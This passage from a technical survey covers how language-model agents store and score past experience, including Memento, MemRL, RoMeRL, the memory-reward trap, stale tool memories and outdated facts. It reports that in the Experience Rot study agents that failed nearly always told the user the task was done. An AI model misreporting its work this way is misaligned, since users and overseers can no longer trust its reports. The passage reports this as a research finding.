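Many language-model agents also combine frozen weights with a growing store of experience. Their records are text, such as a request, the plan the agent tried and whether it worked, and the agent uses a record by adding it to the prompt. The simplest agents retrieve the records most similar to the new request, but similar records are not always useful. Several recent agents therefore also score each record by how well they performed when they used it. This is a form of episodic control, with the score as the estimated return.

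*Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) describes an early example, REMEMBERER. This agent keeps a table of tasks, observations, actions and Q-values, and updates each Q-value with a learning rate of 1/N, where N is the number of updates so far. Each Q-value is roughly the average of the outcomes observed for that entry, so old outcomes count as much as new ones.

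### Memento: learning which past case to consult

In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an agent to answer research questions. One language model plans, and another carries out the plan with tools such as web search. After each task, the agent adds a case to its *case bank*. Each case contains the task, the plan and a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The agent keeps the failures so that the planner can use them as examples of what to avoid.

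The probability that the agent chooses plan a for task s is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

where M is the case bank, μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p is the probability that the frozen language model then writes plan a. Only the retrieval policy μ learns. Choosing a case therefore plays the role of an action, and each case has a Q-value, the expected return from consulting it for the present task:

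Q(s, c) = Σ k(s, sᵢ)Qᵢ / Σ k(s, sⱼ)

Both sums run over earlier tasks for which the agent retrieved the same case. Qᵢ is the value it recorded for task sᵢ, and k is a trained kernel network that measures how alike two tasks are. Neural Episodic Control uses the same weighted average but keeps a separate list for each action instead of each case. Suppose the agent has used a case three times, succeeding on a task with a kernel weight of 8 and failing on two tasks with weights of 1 each. The estimate is 8/10 = 0.8, although the agent succeeded only one time in three. The agent is more likely to retrieve cases with higher estimated values.

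Like Neural Episodic Control, this method learns similarity from old rewards and ignores the age of a record. The benchmark results do not show how much this matters, because Zhou and colleagues replaced the kernel in those experiments. They treated each retrieval as a single decision with an immediate reward and trained a two-layer network to predict whether a case would lead to success. They also tested a simpler version that retrieved cases by the similarity of frozen sentence embeddings.

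The table shows the percentage scores for answers, as judged by another language model:

| Benchmark | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| DeepResearcher (seven sets of questions for web research) | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) | 17.4 | 24.4 |

In a separate comparison on DeepResearcher, retrieving a few cases was enough. The score rose from 72.2 to 77.9 with one case and to 78.5 with four, but was 78.1 with 32.

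The gain from learning over time was smaller. Over five passes through the DeepResearcher questions, accuracy with the trained scoring network rose from 80.5 to 85.4 per cent. Without any cases, it rose from 78.7 to 84.5 per cent, so most of the improvement did not come from the case bank. On the last pass, the trained network scored only 0.6 percentage points higher than plain similarity search.

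Zhou and colleagues also report gains of 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on "out-of-distribution" tasks. They filled the case bank with attempts at four sets of questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2Wiki) and tested the agent on three others (MusiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA), which differ in style and in the information sought. For each new question, the agent retrieved the four most relevant cases. Experience with some factual questions therefore helped with others. But the agent earned its reward for correct answers in both groups, so the reward did not change and a good plan for finding facts remained good.

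A successor, *Memento-Skills* (2026), stores skills, made of instructions and code, instead of raw cases. After a failure, the agent tries to work out which skill was responsible and rewrites it. This could remove outdated advice that Memento would keep, but a wrong diagnosis could damage a skill that still works.

### MemRL: similarity first, usefulness second

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, keep a single score for each memory. A memory consists of the original request, a summary of the attempt and a value Q, which starts at 0. The agent handles a new request in five steps:

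1. It compares the request's embedding with those of stored requests and recalls up to 5 or 10 memories whose similarity exceeds a threshold. If there are none, it works without memory.
2. It ranks the recalled memories by (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · Q, after putting both quantities on a common scale, and keeps the best three or five.
3. The frozen language model attempts the task with these memories in its prompt.
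4. The agent updates every memory in the prompt according to the reward r: Q ← Q + α(r − Q), with α = 0.3.
5. The language model summarises the attempt, and the agent stores the summary as a new memory.

With a reward of 1 for success, a new memory's value rises to 0.3 after one success, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. Of the λ values tested, 0.5 worked best. Ranking by similarity alone retrieved memories that looked relevant but did not help, and ranking by Q alone made performance unstable.

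The agents went through each set of tasks ten times. The table shows *cumulative success*, the share of tasks an agent solved at least once. MemP, the strongest competing method, turns past successes into reusable procedures but does not learn a value for each one.

| Benchmark | Ten attempts without memory | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 0.577 | 0.602 | 0.627 |
| LifelongAgentBench (operating system) | 0.756 | 0.742 | 0.804 |
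| LifelongAgentBench (databases) | 0.928 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 0.928 | 0.919 | 0.981 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.524 | 0.570 | 0.606 |
| Average | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.798 |

Much of this success comes from having ten chances, since an agent without memory reaches 0.743. On the last pass alone, MemRL solved 0.772 of the tasks and MemP 0.736.

The agents could also remember the results of earlier attempts at exactly the same task. To measure how much this helped, Zhang and colleagues tested a version that used feedback only from those attempts. It averaged 0.761, about the same as MemP. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 0.610, very close to the full method's 0.606. Questions on that exam have little in common, with an average similarity of 0.186 compared with 0.518 for ALFWorld, so memories of one question rarely help with another. Zhang and colleagues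 attribute the gain on the exam to memorising solutions through repeated exposure.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-235B the memories that Gemini-3-pro had collected on the exam, and its score rose from 0.150 to 0.531. They take this as evidence that the memories contain general methods of solving problems. But they list no held-out questions for this exam, so Qwen3-235B may largely have been reading solutions to the questions it was answering.

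MemRL's tests on held-out tasks are better evidence of generalisation. With its memory frozen after training, MemRL averaged a 79.4% success rate on new tasks from three benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for MemP, 76.5% for plain similarity search and 70.9% without memory.

Zhang and colleagues also measured forgetting on Humanity's Last Exam. Their *forgetting rate* is the number of tasks that went from success to failure, divided by all failures in the current pass. The average was 0.041 for MemRL and 0.051 for MemP. Removing both MemRL's similarity threshold and the common scale for its scores raised its rate to 0.073, but this does not show how much the threshold contributed on its own. The rate measures whether an agent keeps solutions that still work, not whether it drops those that have stopped working.

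### MemRL's convergence argument assumes a fixed world

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a given task and memory, the average estimate approaches the true expected reward β:

E[Qₜ] − β = (1 − α)ᵗ · (Q₀ − β)

Here t is the number of updates. With α = 0.3, about 17 per cent of the initial error remains after five updates and 3 per cent after ten. Individual estimates keep fluctuating. If success and failure are equally likely and give rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation of the estimates settles at about 0.21.

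The proof assumes that the language model, the evaluator's criteria and the distribution of tasks stay the same, so it does not cover a reward change, which gives β a new value.

The update rule could still adapt if the agent kept using the memory. Suppose a memory's success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.2 and stays there. Its average value falls to 0.69, 0.54 and 0.44 over the next three uses. But MemRL updates only the memories in the prompt. If the left goal's reward drops in the two-corridor building and many memories recommend that goal, the agent has to lower their scores a few at a time. A memory with a low score may never return to the prompt, even if a later change makes it useful again. The proof rules this out by assuming that the agent updates each pair of task and memory infinitely often.

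### The memory-reward trap

Even in a fixed world, MemRL has a further problem because it gives every memory in the prompt the same reward, whether or not that memory contributed. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call the result the *memory-reward trap*. A memory is in the trap if it doesn't help the agent, or even hurts it, but the agent does better on average when it retrieves that memory than when it doesn't.

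Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of tasks with memory A in its prompt and 40 per cent without it. It retrieves A for half of all tasks, so its overall success rate is 65 per cent. Memory B is useless, but its title resembles A's, so the agent retrieves B whenever it retrieves A. Adding B to every prompt or removing it from all of them would not change the overall success rate. But the agent succeeds in 90 per cent of the tasks for which it retrieves B, so B's value approaches 0.9, the same as A's.

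More experience does not correct this error. For an estimate that averages n outcomes, Yang and colleagues show that

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

In the example, the bias is 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25 and the variance of a single outcome is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The expected squared error is 0.0715 after 10 uses and still 0.0626 after 1,000.

The false score does harm when it leads the agent to pick B over a memory that helps. Suppose memory C raises the success rate to 70 per cent on its own and so has a value of 0.7. Suppose also that the agent recalls B and C for a task without A, finds them equally similar to the request, and has room for only one. It picks B because of its higher value, and succeeds 40 per cent of the time instead of 70. Using B without A lowers B's value, on average to 0.75 after one use and 0.65 after two. But the value tends to rise again whenever the agent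 uses B with A. If more than 60 per cent of B's uses are with A, its long-run average value stays above C's 0.7.

*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) simulated a similar case with a simpler score, the share of successes among the tasks for which the agent retrieved a memory. The score could distinguish a useless memory from a useful one retrieved with it only when the agent retrieved the two separately about 30 per cent of the time. It would also adapt to a reward change more slowly than MemRL's values. After 90 successes, a memory's score would fall to 0.5 only after 90 failures, whereas a MemRL value of 1 falls below 0.5 after two failures with a reward of 0. The convergence proofs for both methods assume that success rates do not change.

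Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, its records cannot determine how much any of them contributes, even if it retrieves them in different combinations. Suppose every prompt contains two memories, and the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a certain pair. It might succeed 40 per cent of the time without memories, with the two adding 30 and 20 points, or 20 per cent of the time without them, with the two adding 40 and 30. If every other memory also adds 10 points more in the second case, both explanations fit every pair equally well. The agent can learn that the first memory adds 10 points more than the second, but not whether either is worth including.

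Behnam proposes varying how many memories the agent retrieves and reserving some places for relevant ones it has rarely retrieved. On a shared store built from HotpotQA, this raised the share of memories with a determinable value from 0.1 to 79.7 per cent. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points there but rose by 2.7 points on another benchmark, LoCoMo.

*MemCredit* (2026) proposes measuring a memory's contribution directly, by comparing the outcome with and without it while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. In the example, B would score 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If two memories contain the same essential fact, removing only one has no effect, so the method also makes the comparison in smaller sets of memories. The method requires more than an ordinary log of outcomes, because the agent has to face the same situation with and without the memory.

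When an agent uses old memories to write a new one, *MemQ* (2026) passes some of the new memory's later rewards back to the old ones. After a reward change, a single bad outcome could lower the scores of several related memories. But passing rewards back could also give undeserved credit to more memories.

### Four places per task

Yang and colleagues reduce exposure to the trap by limiting how many memories can compete. Their agent, RoMeRL, keeps at most four for each task:

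| Place | What it holds | When the agent replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Best success | The most efficient successful attempt | When a more efficient attempt succeeds |
| Recovery | The first success after the first failure | Never, once it is filled |
| Useful failure | The failed attempt with the highest score | When a recent failure earns a higher score |
| Latest failure | The most recent failed attempt | After every failure |

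A new memory inherits the score of the place it enters, and later outcomes adjust that score. When there are fewer memories, each one receives more feedback. At the end of training on the operating-system tasks, 9 per cent of RoMeRL's memories had never received an update, compared with 45 per cent of MemRL's.

To test the trap, Yang and colleagues blanked out the useful content of 10 per cent of the memories from the first round but kept their titles, so that the agent would still retrieve them. They then compared the agents after ten rounds:

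| Method | Success in the last round | Average number of score increases for blank memories |
|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 |
| MemRL with a bonus for trying rarely used memories | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 |

The bonus nearly doubled the undeserved credit because it brought more blank memories into successful attempts. RoMeRL reduced this credit but did not eliminate it. The method still gives the same reward to every memory in the prompt, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully solve credit assignment.

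Across three ordinary benchmarks, RoMeRL averaged 0.753 and MemRL 0.724. When limited to four memories per task, MemRL still scored lower than RoMeRL, with 0.806 against 0.824 on operating-system tasks and 0.645 against 0.680 on database tasks. Choosing memories by role therefore seems to help beyond the effect of keeping fewer.

But the same rules could make it harder to adapt to a reward change. Suppose a three-step procedure stops earning a reward, while a five-step procedure still works. The agent can lower the three-step procedure's score and store the failure as a warning. If it had never failed at this task before, it can also store the five-step procedure as its first recovery. But if the recovery place is already full, the agent cannot store the five-step procedure, because it is less efficient than the three-step one and so cannot replace it in the best-success place. Model-Free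 Episodic Control has a similar weakness because it keeps the highest return.

### The bandit experiment

Yang and colleagues did test changing rewards, but in a simple simulation without a language model. The task was a *bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and each choice earns its own reward. The best of the ten actions gave a reward 95 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. One action was best for the first 100 choices, then three others in turn for 25 choices each, and then the first again for 100 choices.

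Each agent could remember two actions. A *consolidated* place held an action with a strong record of success over the whole history, and an *adaptive* place held a recently successful one. Yang and colleagues compared the three possible combinations over 500 random runs. Every percentage in the table is relative to the agent with two consolidated places:

| Measure | Two adaptive places | One of each |
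|---|---|---|
| Total reward lost by not choosing the best action | 23% less | 31% less |
| Delay in adapting to the temporary changes | 44% shorter | 42% shorter |
| Delay in recovering when the first action is best again | 50% longer | 74% shorter |

With two adaptive places, the agent overwrote its memory of the first action during the temporary changes and had to find that action again. With one adaptive and one consolidated place, it adapted almost as quickly and still remembered the first action when that action became best again. This supports keeping some old experience when conditions recur, but the sequence of changes favored the mixed memory because it made the first action best again. Otherwise, the consolidated place would have kept an outdated answer.

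The bandit also leaves out the main difficulties of a language-model agent's memory. Each action is rewarded separately, so one memory cannot be credited for a reward that another produced, and the agent does not have to judge which situations are alike. The bandit does not test RoMeRL's rules either. The bandit's adaptive place always takes a recent success, whereas RoMeRL's recovery place keeps the first success after the first failure. The bandit is therefore not direct evidence that RoMeRL adapts to changed rewards, and the language-model benchmarks for Memento, MemRL and RoMeRL did not change what counted as success.

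## Experiments on language-model agents after tools or facts change

Outside benchmarks, a stored solution can stop working when companies change their software or people change their plans. The harm this causes depends on how closely the language model follows the old record.

### Agents repeat what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. For each task, the agent retrieves one to four stored cases with similar inputs to use as examples.

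The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. It helps when the stored output is right, but the agent also tends to repeat errors in stored outputs. If the agent then stores its own wrong answer, it passes the error on to later tasks.

They compared four rules for adding cases to the memory. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right:

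| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial cases | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The health-records agent did worse with about 2,400 unfiltered cases than with its original 100. In the driving task, Xiong and colleagues also ran versions in which the stored paths were always correct. The agent that stored everything fell further and further behind the error-free version.

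They then had the agents delete any case that they had retrieved several times with poor results on average. When results were checked against the correct answer, this raised the scores to 42.7, 51.8 and 67.7 per cent. When a language model judged the results instead, the score on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, because the judge sometimes removed good cases. The rule would also be slow to remove a stale case, as would any rule that averages over a case's whole history.

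Xiong and colleagues tested changing conditions by sorting the health-records and driving tasks into three groups and presenting one group after another. Performance mostly stayed close to that on the unsorted tasks. But the sorting changed only which situations the agent met at each stage. The right answer to each question stayed the same, so no stored case went out of date.

### When a tool changes without notice

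In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made the stored cases go out of date. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the field where the agent lists a meeting's participants is called "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. In the task list, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

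The agent first does a task itself, such as scheduling a meeting. If it fails, it starts again, up to ten times, so that it always takes a successful experience into the final task, which is of the same kind. An agent with *valid* experience does both tasks on the same version, and one with *out-of-date* experience does them on different versions. A third agent does only the final task.

If the agent uses the old field name, the service doesn't report an error. It replies that it has accepted the request, but ignores the field and stores a meeting without participants. Real services can behave like this too. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five production services ignored an unknown field without reporting an error. The agent can always search the current documentation or look up what the service has stored.

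Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 episodes with six models. These are the success rates on the final task:

| What changed, and where the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, explained nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Meaning of a number, explained in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Field or value, listed only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
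| Field or value, listed in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

In the first row, the documentation is incomplete. For instance, it describes priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying which end is the highest. Agents without experience have to guess, and they succeed when their guess matches the version they are using. Agents with valid experience don't have to guess, because the user explained the numbering in the earlier task. After a change, agents with that same experience do far worse than agents that guess.

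The last row is the most surprising, because the agent failed in about half the runs even though the tool definition it received with the request lists "guests". In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

These figures show when an agent should rely on its memory. Let p be the probability that a tool has changed since the agent last used it. With incomplete documentation, an agent with experience succeeds with probability 1 − 0.77p and one without succeeds with probability 0.63, so memory raises the success rate when p is below 0.48. If the documentation explains the numbering, the probabilities are 1 − 0.58p and 0.88, and the limit falls to 0.21. In the last two rows, agents without experience always succeed, so memory can only save work, and any chance of a change makes relying on it risky.

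### Why the agents did not notice

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it before their first change to the stored data in every run. When the documentation explained a number, they did so in 70 per cent of runs. Agents with experience did so in at most 6 per cent of runs. They were no more suspicious when their experience was out of date. In both cases, agents referred to the earlier task in about a quarter of the runs with visible reasoning. One model wrote, "I already know the format from the previous search."

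An agent's own earlier successful call was enough to mislead it, even when it had not read the old documentation. Where the two versions differed in a field's name or in the structure of a request, the agent had looked nothing up in 135 of the 144 earlier tasks, yet it still used the old field in 61 per cent of the final tasks that followed.

Some agents recovered from mistakes by checking the result afterwards. Where the tool's definition or the documentation showed the change, 97 runs used the old form and then looked up what the service had stored, and 94 of them corrected the error. Another 184 runs used the old form and did not check, and 183 of them failed. Most of the differences between models come from whether they checked. Qwen3.8-Flash checked after every change and succeeded in all of these runs, whereas MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded in 5 per cent.

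### Other forms of memory, and more of it

In these experiments, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested agents that kept their experience in other ways. The final tasks in these tests depended on the earlier one. For example, the user might mention "my review panel" after naming its members in the earlier task. Agents without the earlier task succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time.

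Out-of-date experience lowered success from 100 to 47 per cent when the earlier conversation was still in the prompt. Success fell from 99 to 72 per cent when the agent had written itself a note, from 96 to 76 per cent when it retrieved the three most relevant entries of that note, and from 91 to 61 per cent when it had saved a reusable script. The agents almost always remembered the right people, but many entered them in the wrong field. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often than those with the full conversation. This may explain why their success fell less, although Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

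More experience with the old version made the problem worse. Agents succeeded in 46 per cent of final tasks after one earlier task on that version, 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten. In Neural Episodic Control, old records outweigh new ones because the agent averages them. Here the agent has no new record, but each further success seems to make it less likely to look for one.

### What it takes to make an agent check

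Xu and colleagues tried several remedies for agents whose conversation contained out-of-date experience. The table shows the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of calls to the language model per task. With valid experience, agents needed about three calls.

| Remedy | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% (4.0) | 23% (4.8) |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% (3.9) | Not tested |
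| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% (4.0) | Not tested |
| The same instruction in the request itself | 99% (3.7) | 25% (5.1) |
| Documentation in the standing instructions | 54% (3.5) | Not tested |
| Documentation in the request itself | 99% (2.9) | Not tested |
| Service shows what it has stored after each change | 79% (4.6) | Not tested |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% (6.5) | 69% (10.6) |

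Announcing the update barely helped. A standing instruction to read the documentation did harm, because 98 per cent of agents followed it in the earlier task but only 4 per cent did in the final one. By then they had also read the old documentation, which may have made them more confident. Putting the same sentence in the request itself worked almost perfectly, but only if the documentation contained the answer. When nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, this increased the amount of text the model had to read by 40 per cent.

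Checking the result was the only remedy that worked well without good documentation, but it took two to three times as many calls. Having the service show the result automatically took fewer calls but was less reliable. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that was plainly wrong and did nothing about it.

A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), recommends that agents record which tool version each memory belongs to, and notes that few systems do. This label helps only if something makes the agent act on it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding a version label to the agent's notes reduced the loss from 27 to 20 percentage points, whereas putting the current documentation next to the notes reduced it to 10.

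The services in *Experience Rot* are small and artificial, and each pair of versions differs in a single detail. None of the six models is among the strongest available, and the agents ran in a simple loop without a separate planning or checking step. But stronger models also make outdated tool calls. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which renames tools, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.33 calls per task to commands that were no longer valid, compared with 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

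### A changed tool is not a changed reward

Renaming a field in the calendar changes the environment's transitions. The user still wants a meeting with the right participants, but the agent's action now has a different effect. In the two-corridor building, this is like the left door leading somewhere new while both goals keep their rewards.

If a memory records only that a call worked, the stored value of that call is too high whether the tool has changed or the result is no longer wanted. An agent with the habit that Xu and colleagues found, repeating its last successful call without checking the tool's current definition, will therefore probably also repeat the call when its result is no longer wanted.

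The remedies carry over less well to changed rewards. Checking the result of a tool call works because the agent can compare what the user asked for with what the service stored. An agent that looks around will similarly notice if the left door leads to the wrong corridor. But if the left goal's reward has dropped from 4 to 1, the agent still arrives where it meant to, so checking its location reveals nothing wrong. It can learn of the change only by receiving the new reward or being told about it.

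Language-model agents have an advantage here because people usually state what they want in the request, and the agents made good use of information placed there. A change that the user spells out may therefore cause little trouble. It is harder for an agent to adapt when an old procedure still fits the request but serves a different aim. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) tests this by keeping a stored procedure fixed while the requirements of web tasks change. For example, a procedure for finding the cheapest product still describes a shop's website accurately when the customer begins to care more about fast delivery. The agent is likely to retrieve the procedure because it is relevant to the task, even though it may no longer serve the customer.

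### Noticing that a memory is out of date

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant can recognise such a change from an indirect remark. A user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says they have broken a leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a bicycle when the user asks for a commuting plan. This is closer to a reward change than *Experience Rot* is, because the assistant can still give the same advice, but it is now worth less.

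The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, such as a user who lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. Chao and colleagues test each scenario in three ways: with a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that wrongly assumes it does, and an ordinary request that depends on the new situation.

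In the table, each pair of percentages gives the score for changes to the same fact and then for changes to a linked one:

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
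| CUPMEM, with GPT-4o-mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro usually identified a fact as out of date when asked about it, but accepted the same fact in most requests that assumed it was true. The models tested date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, the assistant is supposed to infer that a user has left Portland from the user's finding a scorpion in a boot.

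LightMem, a memory system that stores and retrieves notes about the user, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 per cent of the requests with a false assumption, but 99 per cent of its answers to those requests were still wrong. The errors began when it stored the new remark. The old memory was among the three it compared with the new one in 60.5 per cent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 per cent of these old memories for updating.

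Chao and colleagues responded by designing CUPMEM, which makes this decision as soon as new information arrives. It looks for old memories that the information could affect, including those about other parts of the user's life, and marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. Without CUPMEM, the same language model scored 8.7 per cent. But on ordinary requests CUPMEM scored well below Gemini-3.1-pro, so marking which memories were valid did not ensure that the assistant used them in its plans.

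A simpler experiment shows how much harm an old fact can do even when the model also sees the new one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. For each of 74 questions, they prepared two sets of four statements. One set contained the current fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version of the fact.

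Both models answered every question correctly when only unrelated statements surrounded the current fact. When the outdated fact was also present, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8 per cent. All 50 errors repeated the outdated fact. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of 100 questions fell from 45 to 32 per cent, although the retrieved text always included the current fact.

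Part of this effect may come from facts the models learned in training. The "outdated" facts were often true in the real world, and the "current" ones were invented. In one example, the models had to answer that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, although an older statement correctly named Beaumarchais. The experiment therefore can't separate a bias toward older statements from a bias toward facts learned in training. The gap between the two models suggests that stronger models are less affected by outdated facts.

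### Experience from the wrong task

A record can also be accurate but come from a different kind of task. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) divided the tasks in two text-based environments into easy and hard types and tested a frozen language model, Ministral 3-8B, on the hard ones. Without memory, the model solved none of ALFWorld's hard household tasks. It solved 11.5 per cent with two records of easy tasks in its prompt and 47 per cent with two records of hard tasks.

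Mismatched records also helped in ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments, raising the success rate from 5.1 to 12.2 per cent. When the agent retrieved four records at the start of each task, its success rate was 17.7 per cent with records of easy tasks and 13.0 per cent with records of hard ones. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the hard records there were longer, contained more failures and were less reusable.

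Records from the wrong task did little harm because the environments' rules had not changed, so the records still showed how to phrase commands and handle objects correctly. The model also performed so poorly without records that bad ones could hardly make it worse, whereas most agents in *Experience Rot* could do the task without experience.

Training can teach a model to make better use of imperfect records. Ferraz and colleagues trained models on easy tasks with retrieved experience in the prompt, then froze them. In ALFWorld, the trained Ministral model did better on hard tasks when it had access to its own first attempts, even though all 61 had failed. In ScienceWorld, however, access to its own attempts made it do worse. They did not train a model on outdated records, though doing so might teach it when not to rely on them.

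### Memories that an agent keeps rewriting

Many agents use a language model to condense their records into general lessons and revise those lessons after each new task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this process can ruin a memory even when nothing in the world changes.

Their clearest test used 19 visual puzzles, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to these puzzles, updating the lessons after each solution. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53 per cent of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Both methods used the same solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

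To find out which part of the process was responsible, they compared several ways of updating the memory on a larger set of puzzles:

| How the agent updates its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but does not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
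| Keeps the original records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Stronger models also had this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four agents full control of their own memories for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 rose from 78 to 80 per cent and then fell to 68, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 per cent and then fell to 48. The other two ended no higher than they had scored without memory.

The lessons went wrong when the model combined experiences that did not belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted its lessons too closely to a few examples. Rewriting would cause a further problem after a reward change, because an agent that had merged old and new experience into a single rule could not identify which part of the rule predates the change. An agent that keeps separate records can delete the outdated ones.

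### Linking lessons to their evidence

Lessons still have the advantage of being short. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that keeps the lessons but links each one to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full record. The agent starts with all the lessons and is told to open the record when a lesson is vague, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt.

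Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with an agent that had the same lessons but no links, on eight sets of tasks. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed in 6.5 per cent of cases with the lessons alone and 4.5 per cent with the links. Chance accounts for much of this, since the agent failed in 9.7 per cent of cases when it was run again without memory. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone.

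The links helped most when the agent opened a record after a blocked attempt or a doubt about a lesson. In those cases, it outscored the agent without links by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had prompted the search.

But the tasks' rules stayed the same, so an old record was always reliable evidence. If the rules had changed, an old record would have supported the outdated lesson. For example, an agent that traced "put participants in the attendees field" back to its source would find an attempt in which that had worked. Links to evidence correct lessons that were wrong from the start, but not lessons that were right when the agent wrote them and later became outdated.

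### Choosing which records to keep

Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, limited the memory of a GPT-5-mini agent working on ALFWorld tasks to 50 records and had it discard the lowest-scoring ones. Records score higher if they are successful, specific and often used, and lower if they are old, redundant or failed.

With ordinary records, the method of choosing which ones to keep made no clear difference. Of 100 tasks, agents solved an average of 86 without memory, 97.5 with unlimited memory, 96 when they discarded the oldest record, and 96 or 97.5 with the two versions of the scoring rule. The main benefit of selection was a smaller memory.

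Reddy then added three fake failed attempts after every real record. The share of relevant records among the five retrieved fell from 20.2 to 12.4 per cent with an unlimited memory, and from 15.8 to 3.8 per cent when the agent discarded its oldest records. With one version of the scoring rule, the share barely changed, from 16.9 to 16.6 per cent. The success rates of the agents with memory, between 94 and 97 per cent, were still too close to tell apart, and Reddy ran this test only once.

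Stale records would be much harder to filter out than these fakes. The score is designed to penalise records labelled as failures, as the fakes were, but a stale record is labelled as a success and, if it concerns a common task, has also been used often. Only its age and any recent poor results would lower its score, and the agent may see no poor results if the service accepts outdated requests without returning an error.

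### Why studies disagree about memory after a change

Xu and colleagues found that experience from before a change does serious harm, but other studies report that memory helps. *ScrambleToolBench* found that a persistent memory reduced the number of outdated calls per task from 3.67 to 2.05 for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but raised it from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

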